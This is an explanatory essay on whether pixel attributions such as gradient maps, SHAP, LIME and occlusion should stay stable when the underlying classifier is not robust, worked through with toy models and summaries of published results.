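# Should an explanation be stable when the model it explains is not? Exact pixel attributions and the stable aspects of a predictor

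## What saliency maps report and what it means for them to be stable

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The heatmap displays an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one for each input feature (in an image, each pixel). An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an attribution. People want explainers because a modern image classifier has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network labelled a photograph "gazelle" or a tissue slide "malignant". A doctor may want to know which part of the "malignant" slide to examine, and an engineer may want to check that the network was not responding to something irrelevant in the corner.

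Many of these maps change sharply when the image barely changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a trailer truck and altered its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The label stayed the same, but the bright region of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. We need to know what the map measures before we can say whether that is a defect, and whether it lies in the explainer or in the network.

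### From a score to a heatmap

An image classifier computes a raw score, the logit, for each class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Saliency maps normally start from the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient maps to deep networks, explains the preference for raw scores when discussing a related technique that synthesises an image typical of a class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so a method that follows the probability may end up tracking those other classes instead.

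The reasoning behind saliency maps began with a linear model, in which the score s is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures that pixel's importance, and the weights are the same for every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any one image it can be approximated by a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion, which matches the network's score and slope at that image. The weights of this function are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, which together form the gradient. A partial derivative of 3 means that raising the pixel by a tiny amount t raises the score by about 3t. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

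Turning those numbers into a picture requires a few more choices. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of a pixel's three colour values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the sign gave clearer pictures for natural photographs. They suggested this may be because a ball produces negative derivatives when it is darker than its background and positive ones when it is lighter, although the correct label is the same. They also capped the most extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with huge derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

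### Gradients and differences

A gradient explainer works with infinitesimal changes, whereas a difference explainer, more crudely, removes a feature and records how far the score moves. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods that work by removal and sorts them by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the result.

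Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if a ball remained in view, the network's label became "tennis ball". When occlusion is applied to one feature at a time, the contribution of feature i is the score of the original input minus the score with feature i set to a baseline value, often zero.

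Removing one feature at a time goes wrong when features can stand in for each other. Take a score equal to the larger of x1 and x2, with both at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a contribution of zero, although the score would fall to zero without the pair. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a remedy from game theory, the Shapley value. It adds the features one by one, notes how much the score rises when feature i arrives, and averages that rise over all possible orders of arrival:

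φ_i = Σ_A [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

Here d is the number of features, A runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(A) is the score when only the features in A are present. In the example, each feature receives one half. The contributions always add up to the score minus its baseline value. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so SHAP computes v(A) by averaging the score over plausible values of those features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution reduces to its weight times its deviation from its average.

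Gradients and occlusion differences are closely related. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a feature's occlusion contribution, with a zero baseline, equals its value times the average of its derivative between zero and that value. The gradient is the same derivative at the feature's actual value only. They called gradient attributions local and difference attributions global, and illustrated the contrast with a linear forecast of capital, 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts invested. But if 100,000 goes into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, their contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking. An investor needs the gradient to decide where to put one more euro, and the contributions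 to see where the money came from. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, accordingly advised comparing local attributions only with local ones, and global with global.

The gradient can also miss a feature that produced the entire score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input grows and then levels off. On the flat part the derivative is zero, so a gradient explainer gives that input no credit. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. Like occlusion, it needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, considered the score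 x1 times x2 at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0) Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, and against (1, 0) it gives all the credit to x2.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another common explainer. LIME makes many copies of an image with random patches greyed out, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The attribution consists of the linear model's coefficients, one per patch.

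SmoothGrad grew out of a complaint about gradient maps, which tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Perhaps the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision; or perhaps the derivatives fluctuate so sharply over tiny distances that their value at any single point means little. Working from the idea of fluctuating derivatives, they averaged:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [ M(x + ε_1) + … + M(x + ε_n) ]

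M(x) is the gradient map at image x, n is the number of noisy copies, and each ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of pixel values, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with, so a cleaner map was not yet evidence of a more accurate one.

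### Four ways for a model to lack robustness

Researchers use "robust" and "stable" loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the definitions and finds that different papers may call the same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity". From here on, "robust" describes models and "stable" describes explanations. "Robust" still has four meanings, because a small change to the input can alter a model's label, score, gradient or internal representation.

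The most familiar case is label robustness, which fails on adversarial examples, images with tiny doctored changes that make a network name the wrong object. A label can flip when the scores barely move. If two classes score 2.01 and 2.00, a shift of 0.02 in one score can be enough. The top score can also drop from 9 to 5 without changing the label, provided the runner-up stays at 3.

The gradient can change sharply while the label and score hold steady. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, yet the derivatives varied by a sizeable fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, to first order, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.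 A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map never changes. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, and they have so many input dimensions that many tiny changes can add up.

A model's representation is the pattern of activations in one of its hidden layers. Subhash and colleagues note that two similar inputs can produce similar outputs while activating different hidden neurons. How much a representation changes also depends on the layer. When Zeiler and Fergus slightly shifted, scaled and rotated images, the first layer's features changed dramatically and the top layer's changed much less. The network's output was stable to shifts and scaling.

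Separately from all of these, an explanation can be unstable, meaning that the attribution changes a lot between similar inputs. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) measures this with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input within a small neighbourhood. The result depends on the explainer as well as the model. An explainer that returns the same picture for every image is perfectly stable, whatever the network does. LIME can be unstable even when the model is linear, because a tiny change in the pixels may change the patches into which it divides the image, and therefore the patch scores.

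A plain gradient explainer's map is the network's gradient, so the map changes exactly when the gradient does. Ghorbani and colleagues argued that the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the difference between the two maps comes from the network. They also tested random changes, raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units in 512 photographs. On average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels stayed the same for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

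### A scorer with a ripple

A model with two inputs is enough to bring the difficulty out. Let the score be

s = x1 + 0.01 sin(100 x2)

The first input moves the score in the ordinary way. The second adds a ripple that never raises or lowers the score by more than 0.01 but completes a full cycle every 0.063 units. Differentiating the ripple multiplies its height, 0.01, by its frequency, 100, so the gradient is (1, cos(100 x2)). With x1 held at 1 and a zero baseline for the contributions, three nearby inputs look like this:

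| x2 | Score | Gradient | Contributions of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.0157 | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) |
| 0.0314 | 1.00 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

Occlusion and SHAP give the same contributions because the score is the sum of a term in x1 and a term in x2, so the order in which they are removed makes no difference. A heatmap that drops signs would show x2 as bright as x1, then black, then bright again.

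If the classifier outputs "yes" whenever s exceeds 0.5, its label is robust here, and so is its score, which moves by at most 0.01 across the table, but its gradient is not. Whether its representation is robust depends on how the network computes s. If one hidden unit holds sin(100 x2) and the output layer multiplies it by 0.01, the unit's value swings from 0 to 1 and back. If the hidden unit holds 0.01 sin(100 x2) instead, its value hardly moves, though the two networks compute the same function.

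At the first input, the gradient explainer gives x2 the same attribution as x1, while the difference explainer gives it zero. The gradient is exact for small steps. Starting from x2 = 0, a step of 0.001 in either input raises the score by almost exactly 0.001. But a step of 0.1 in x1 raises the score by 0.1, while the same step in x2 lowers it by about 0.005. The difference explainer captures that imbalance, but its answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline for x1 is 1 instead of 0, the contribution of x1 vanishes and only the ripple gets any credit.

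Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and the usual way of computing SHAP all fit a linear function to the model around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they fit over and in how they measure the misfit. They also proved that if the model is not linear, an explanation that fits closely in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other. In the ripple example, the best linear fit within a thousandth of x2 = 0 has a slope of 1 in x2, while the best least-squares slope over the range from −0.1 to 0.1 is about 0.02. Han and colleagues conclude that no explanation is best until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and Sarpong and Commey similarly regard the question of which attribution is correct as usually ill-posed.

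That answer is sound for a mathematician who can specify the neighbourhood. A person looking at a heatmap has seldom specified one and probably assumes that the map holds for images that look the same. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much such a user learns about the model from an explanation. It concludes that the user learns nothing useful from the common explainers unless the user may also assume that the model is robust or simple. Someone who receives the gradient (1, 1) for the ripple scorer, without knowing how quickly the gradient changes, cannot tell that the derivative with respect to x2 is zero only 0.0157 away. The contributions (1, 0) would have misled the same person about the effect of a step of 0.001.

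## The question posed in 2018 and its answer by purpose

In a short workshop paper in June 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, computer scientists at MIT, asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not robust. They spent most of the paper measuring how unstable common explainers are, and raised the question only in the closing discussion, where they answered it in a single paragraph. The measurements matter for interpreting that answer because the models used in them turn out to be robust in some senses and not in others.

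### Two reasons for wanting stability

The first reason they gave is that an explanation of the area around an input, whether a heatmap, a decision tree or a linear model, should stay roughly constant across that area. The second is that someone may want to use the explanation as a simple stand-in for the complex model to make predictions at nearby inputs, which only works if the explanation doesn't have to change for each one.

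For a gradient explainer the second reason has an exact form. Suppose the gradient g changes by at most L times the distance moved from x. Then anyone who takes a step δ and predicts the new score s from the old gradient makes an error of at most

|s(x + δ) − s(x) − g(x)·δ| ≤ (L/2) ‖δ‖²

because the gradient cannot have drifted far by the time the step ends. A small L therefore makes the explanation usable over longer steps. The guarantee depends on g being the true gradient at x.

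The first reason is weaker, since it assumes that a single account of the whole area exists. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of thresholds. Its first threshold is at 3 on one feature, so two inputs that differ only in having values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches. The tree may well use different features in each branch, so a correct explanation ought to change between the two inputs.

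### The estimate

In symbols, their local Lipschitz estimate at an input x is

L̂(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

where E(x) is the attribution for x and the bars denote Euclidean length. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out, this is a Lipschitz constant of the explainer and not of the model. They kept it local because nobody expects two very different inputs to have the same explanation.

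For the ripple scorer, the gradients (1, 1) at x2 = 0 and (1, −1) at x2 = 0.0314 differ by 2 over a distance of 0.0314, a ratio of about 64. The ratio is highest, at about 72, for a slightly closer neighbour at x2 = 0.0233. With L = 72, the inequality above guarantees an error below 0.001 only for steps of up to about 0.005. For the difference explainer's contributions, the ratio never exceeds 1 at the same point.

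The ratio also depends on the scale of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten raises it tenfold. For the plain sum x1 + x2, the ratio is 0 for gradients and 1 for contributions, though no one would call either explanation unstable. Subhash and colleagues warn that this dependence on scale makes explainers with different ranges hard to compare. The warning matters for the 2018 results because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola held that no value of the ratio is ideal in itself and used it only to compare explainers.

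For data made up of categories, such as a defendant's sex, small continuous changes mean little. A second version of the measure therefore takes the maximum only over examples in the test set within ε of x. This version is easy to compute but weaker, because it can miss instability between those examples.

They set ε to 0.1 throughout. To find the worst neighbour in the continuous version, they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point based on earlier results. They allowed 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A limited search can only underestimate the true maximum. For convenience, they searched a box instead of a ball, so every feature could move by up to 0.1 at once. In a 784-pixel image, the corners of that box lie 2.8 from the centre.

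*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) credits the 2018 paper with the first formal stability metric for explanations of single predictions. Researchers still use the metric. For example, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) keeps the radius of 0.1 and takes the maximum over 30 sampled neighbours.

### What they measured

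They tested seven explainers: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, plain saliency maps, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. In an opening illustration with only two input features, LIME and SHAP gave fairly steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points and often disagreed with each other.

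They explained random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on standard tabular datasets. They used only LIME and SHAP because the other explainers need a network's gradients or activations. Two nearly identical entries in the Boston housing data received considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk scores, they explained a logistic regression. They compared about 600 of its test records using the second version of the estimate.

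The image experiments are more striking. In one, faint random noise added to a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection barely moved the network's probability for its chosen class but dramatically changed the explanations from LIME and occlusion. Another used a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and searched for the small alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most disrupt the explanation. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, and the network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the altered version, yet the two saliency maps are remarkably different. The search needed so much computation for photographs of this size that it was run on only a few.

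Overall, they found gradient-based explainers more stable than LIME and SHAP. The smaller search budget should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, which strengthens the finding. But both draw random samples, and Conti and colleagues stress that such methods can give different attributions for the same input on different runs. If attributions differ by 0.01 between runs, a pair of inputs only 0.0001 apart scores 100 from sampling alone.

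### The answer by purpose

In the discussion, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise. The object matters in the same way for every input, but the noise matters only for some. They ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels.

They doubted that the question has an absolute answer and considered what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the model may want an exact trace from output back to input. In that case, "influence" should have a broad meaning, and the noisy pixels belong in the explanation. Someone else may want to understand both the predictor and the phenomenon it models. For that person, they wrote, the explanation must concentrate on the stable relevant aspects of the input, such as those the model uses consistently in a neighbourhood, and ignore the unstable ones. They added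 that this second purpose may even require the explanation to be more stable than the model is robust.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, take a similar view of instability in general. Instability can come from the explainer, the model, or a user's own idea of which cases are alike, and they hold that whether it counts as a failure depends partly on what the user needs. But the 2018 version of the argument rests on several premises, some of which hold better than others.

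### Which kind of robustness is missing?

The bull mastiff example fits awkwardly with a question about models that are not robust, since the change hardly affected the network's output. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same two researchers concluded that most explainers are unstable even when the model is robust, by which they evidently meant that its predictions hold steady.

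However, a score can change even when the probability is steady. The companion paper reports a noisy MNIST digit whose probability changed by no more than 0.0001. Near certainty, the softmax turns large differences in raw score into tiny differences in probability. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and a lead of 12 gives 0.99999, so a change that small could hide a large change in the scores. The bull mastiff is better evidence because, at a probability of 0.73, a change of 0.0001 means that the lead of "bull mastiff" over all other classes combined moved by about 0.001 at most. The gradient was not robust between the two photographs, although the label and that lead were.

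We know much less about the tabular results. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that the input changes should be too subtle to alter the prediction much, but their formula doesn't require this, and they report probabilities only for images. A random forest's output can jump whenever an input crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so some of their worst pairs may fall on either side of a threshold, as 2.99 and 3.01 do when the threshold is 3. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects that using the ratio to judge an explainer near a decision boundary blames the explainer for the model's fault.

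Image classifiers can also change their predictions when the input changes slightly. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. They propose counting two inputs as similar only if their logits for the predicted class are also close. Later metrics include the model's own changes in the ratio.

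When the score jumps, an explanation that did not change would be wrong, and few people would ask for one. The 2018 question is hard only in cases like the bull mastiff, where the label and score remain stable but the gradient changes sharply.

### What "stable" picks out

The imagined classifier relies consistently on the object, which is also relevant to the true class. The noise has neither property, so the example doesn't show which of the two matters. The phrase "stable relevant aspects" combines them, although the clarification that follows mentions only consistent use in a neighbourhood.

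Real models can rely consistently on the wrong features. In the companion paper, a network trained to have stable explanations labelled a photograph of a deer "ship", and the explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error. If the network relies on that background in every slightly altered copy of the photograph, a rule that keeps whatever the model uses consistently across such copies will report the background as a stable aspect. That report would be useful for checking the predictor, but not for learning about deer.

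The decision tree has the opposite mismatch. On each side of the threshold, the tree may use features that are relevant to the outcome but that it ignores on the other side. A rule that drops whatever changes within the neighbourhood would drop good reasons along with the noise. *ExSum* even states that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness", where robustness means the stability of explanations. It also offers the best defence of the 2018 view, which is that erratic behaviour is harder to understand because it makes general patterns harder to find.

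The ripple scorer shows why the relevant features cannot be determined from the model alone. Its stable aspect is x1, because only the slope in x2 changes. If the quantity being modelled does not depend on x2, the ripple is an artefact. But if it oscillates with x2, as the height of the sea does with time, the model has learned the ripple correctly. The formula for s is the same in both cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether the noisy pixels of an actual image classifier carry information.

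### The predictor and the phenomenon

The second purpose in the 2018 answer combines two goals, understanding the predictor and understanding the phenomenon. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that these goals can require different attributions, depending on how SHAP fills in missing features. Interventional SHAP fills them in without regard to the known features, while observational SHAP uses values that usually occur with the known features.

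Suppose the score is x1, so the model ignores x2. In the data, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the interventional version gives the attribution (1, 0). In the observational version, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.9, because x1 is then probably high as well. The credit for x2 is 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which averages to 0.45. The attribution is therefore (0.55, 0.45), which gives almost half the credit to a feature the model ignores.

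Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs.

Which version is better depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by the interventional version, because the observational version can give credit to features that the model ignores, and changing those doesn't affect the prediction. They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. To predict it,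 they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational version recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group.

A biologist could also get a better list by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated genes, the interventional version recovered more true genes than it had with the Lasso. They concluded that the choice depends on the application, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes that choice as a source of controversy.

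Stability does not help with this choice. In the two-feature example, the interventional and observational attributions both change smoothly with the input, with Lipschitz constants of 1 and about 1.1 respectively, but they disagree about whether x2 matters.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, takes up the 2018 remark and defends the link between stability and the phenomenon. Measurements have limited precision, so an explanation that changes within the margin of error is a poor guide to the world. Hancox-Li's main test, however, is whether several partly independent methods or models produce the same explanation. Equally accurate models of the COMPAS data can fail this test, because some give more importance to race and less to criminal history, while others do the reverse. An explanation of any one of those models could be perfectly stable between similar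 defendants and still mislead a reader about what predicts reoffending.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. But they think researchers who study a medical model to learn the signs of a disease need more faithful detail, just as people debugging a model do. In their view, the simpler explanation is for a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. The 2018 answer, by contrast, would give the medical researchers only the stable aspects.

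The answer by purpose therefore needs a further division. Someone who wants to understand only the predictor should want to know about the noisy pixels if the predictor uses them, perhaps in summary. Leaving them out makes more sense for someone studying the phenomenon, provided there is evidence from outside the model that they are noise.

### Can an explanation be more stable than its model?

The stronger claim in the 2018 discussion compares the stability of an explanation with the robustness of a model. A linear score with a weight of 5 has a Lipschitz constant of 5, and its gradient map has a constant of 0. For the ripple scorer, the constants are about 1.4 and 100. By these numbers, the first explanation is already more stable than its model and the second is far less stable. But the constants for a score and its gradient map are in different units, so "more stable than the model" has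 no fixed meaning until someone chooses a way to compare them.

The claim makes sense as a description of filtering. If a model's reliance on noise varies from input to input, an explanation that leaves out the noise must vary less than a complete one. For the ripple scorer, such an explanation would be (1, 0) everywhere, which is correct for the broad trend but not for very small steps.

A strict limit on how fast explanations may change also has a drawback. As Subhash and colleagues note, it mutes even the changes that alter the prediction. Suppose the decision tree relies wholly on one feature at 2.99 and wholly on another at 3.01, so the correct attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They differ by 1.41 over a distance of 0.02, a ratio of about 71. Any limit below this ratio makes the attribution wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

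In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed the model instead. Their self-explaining networks compute a score as a weighted sum of features or learned concepts, with weights that depend on the input and also serve as the explanation. During training, a penalty applies whenever the score's actual gradient departs from the one those weights imply, which pushes the network to behave like a linear model around each input. The two researchers measured stability against changes in the concepts rather than the pixels. On MNIST, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.11 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent at its heaviest setting. A network trained this way has a steadier gradient, so an explanation of it can be both exact and stable. Someone who has to explain a model already in use cannot take this approach.

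## How far a model's robustness determines the stability of its explanations

The robustness a model needs for stable explanations depends on the explainer. SHAP and occlusion compare scores, so a robust score is enough to limit how fast their attributions change. A gradient map can change abruptly while the score barely moves, so it needs a stronger condition.

### From a robust score to stable SHAP values

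Suppose a score f has Lipschitz constant L, so that the scores of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derived a limit on SHAP from this. Write x_A for the input x with every feature outside the set A replaced by zero. Subtracting SHAP's formula for feature i at a second input x′ from the same formula at x, and regrouping the terms, gives

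φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′) = Σ_A w_A { [f(x_A with i) − f(x′_A with i)] − [f(x_A) − f(x′_A)] }

where w_A stands for the factorial weights in SHAP's formula. Each square bracket now compares x and x′ after the same features have gone from both. Removing the same features can only bring two inputs closer together, so each bracket is at most L‖x − x′‖ in size, and the difference between two brackets is at most twice that. The weights add up to 1, so the whole sum obeys the same limit:

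|φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′)| ≤ 2L ‖x − x′‖

This covers one feature. To cover all d of them, Khan and colleagues assume the worst, that every contribution changes by the full amount at once. They measure size with a p-norm, which adds up the p-th powers of the entries and takes the p-th root (p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length). The whole attribution then satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2 d^(1/p) L ‖x − x′‖

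With four features and p = 2, SHAP's attributions change at most 4L times as fast as the input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the limit rises to about 776L, too weak to give any useful assurance of stability.

The limit can be far above the actual rate of change. For a linear score with a zero baseline, each contribution is a weight times a pixel value, so the attribution never changes faster than L, however many pixels there are. Occlusion has the same guarantee as SHAP, since its contributions are also differences between two scores, but it can come much closer to the worst case. For example, if the score is the smallest pixel value in the image, with one pixel at 0.9 and the rest at 1, blacking out any pixel reduces the score to zero, so occlusion assigns 0.9 to every pixel. Raising the darkest pixel to 0.95 increases all 150,528 contributions by 0.05, so the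 ratio of attribution change to image change is 388, although L is 1. SHAP divides the same score equally among the pixels, so its ratio is 1/388.

The proof also assumes that missing features are filled in the same way for both inputs. In observational SHAP, the fill-in values depend on the known features, so two similar inputs may get different values, and the proof then needs a further assumption.

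### When a score is only usually robust

A network's Lipschitz constant is often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate, according to *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025). Khan and colleagues therefore ask only that the model's score be robust for most pairs of inputs drawn from the data and within a distance r of each other. They call a score probabilistically Lipschitz if it changes by at most L times the distance for at least a share 1 − α of these pairs. They define an explainer's astuteness as the share of pairs whose attributions differ by at most λ times the distance. This treats robustness as a matter of degree, whereas a related theorem by Tan and Tian (2023) sorts models into robust and non-robust.

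For λ = 2 d^(1/p) L, Khan and colleagues conclude that SHAP has an astuteness of at least 1 − β, with β no smaller than α. The two can differ because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features missing. A classifier that behaves well on complete photographs may behave erratically when half the pixels are blacked out. Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution includes such masked inputs but that they are rare, in which case β approaches α. The assumption of rarity is puzzling, because the rarer masked inputs are, the less α reflects the model's behavior on them. The version of the result without probabilities avoids this problem if L also holds for masked inputs.

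Their experiments support the general direction of the result. They trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, a weak one and none. Astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the limit was tighter. Across seven datasets and four kinds of model, measured astuteness was always above the guaranteed level, by 0.003 to 0.761 on average depending on the case, and they accept that a tighter bound may exist. The bound is also a poor guide to choosing an explainer. RISE, which averages the score over random subsets containing a feature, has a bound half as large as SHAP's because its formula contains one score instead of a difference, but it was consistently less astute than SHAP in their tests.

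The guarantee can fail altogether for LIME on tabular data, which has an optional step that sorts each feature into bins. With this step, inputs in the same bins receive identical explanations, while inputs on opposite sides of a bin edge can receive completely different ones, even if the model is very smooth.

### Gradients need limited curvature

A Lipschitz bound on the score limits only the size of a gradient map. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, no gradient is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. But they can differ by that much however close the inputs are. The bound helps SHAP because SHAP subtracts scores, and nearby inputs must have similar scores. A derivative divides a difference in score by a step that shrinks to zero, so similar scores don't guarantee similar gradients.

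The ripple scorer's score has a constant of at most 1.42. Khan and colleagues' formula therefore limits the rate at which its SHAP attributions can change to about 4, and the true rate is 1. The gradient's constant is 100, and a finer ripple widens the gap. A ripple of height a and frequency b has a slope of up to ab and a second derivative of up to ab². Changing the height from 0.01 to 0.001 and the frequency from 100 to 1,000 keeps the maximum slope at 1 and makes the score steadier, but it raises the gradient's constant to 1,000.

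What a stable gradient map needs is a limit on curvature, meaning on the Hessian. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained one by adding up the Hessian's effect along a path from x to x′. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ H* × (length of the path)

and along a straight path the length is just the distance between the inputs. For a one-layer network, which applies an activation function to the weighted sum w·x, the size of the Hessian is the activation's second derivative times ‖w‖². *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, accordingly traces the stability of gradient maps to the activation's curvature and the size of the weights. The same two factors govern Integrated Gradients, along with the distance from the baseline.

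Many image networks have no finite H* because they use the ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and so has a kink at zero. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions, so its gradient map is constant inside a region and can jump at the border, even if the score has a modest Lipschitz constant. Sarpong and Commey list continuity as a weaker requirement than Lipschitz stability, and note that raw gradient maps meet neither in practice.

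### Changing the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani and colleagues exploited this curvature when they moved the bright region from the truck to the cloud. Their program took 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, and never altered any pixel by more than 8 units. It returned the image whose map had changed most among those that kept their label. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, no direction changes the map, so they replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, during the search and then checked the final image on the original network.

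They attribute the fragility partly to the number of pixels. In a one-layer network with activation function a, a small change δ to the input changes each entry of the gradient by the fraction (w·δ) a″/a′, where a′ and a″ are the first and second derivatives of a. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For equal weights whose vector has length 1, that sum is √d, or 388 for the colour image, so many invisible changes add up. But the fraction is the same for every pixel, so the map becomes stronger or weaker as a whole and keeps its pattern. A heatmap scaled to a fixed total would not change. Moving the bright region to the cloud takes at least two hidden units with different weights.

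Depth also affects whether the step that most disturbs the map is the one that most disturbs the score. The two steps are the same in the one-layer network, but Ghorbani and colleagues showed that this does not hold with two layers. They also measured the angle between the steps for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and concluded that the steps can be at right angles. A network can therefore resist attacks on its labels, or even on its scores, and still have a map that is easy to disturb.

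Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the target map in advance. They searched for a slightly altered image that minimised both the distance between its map and the target map and the change in the network's output. They gave a photograph of a dog the explanation for a cat, and altered another image so that its heatmap read "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 images for each of six explainers. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In further tests on four network designs, they also kept the scores before the softmax roughly constant, so the softmax was not hiding large changes in those tests.

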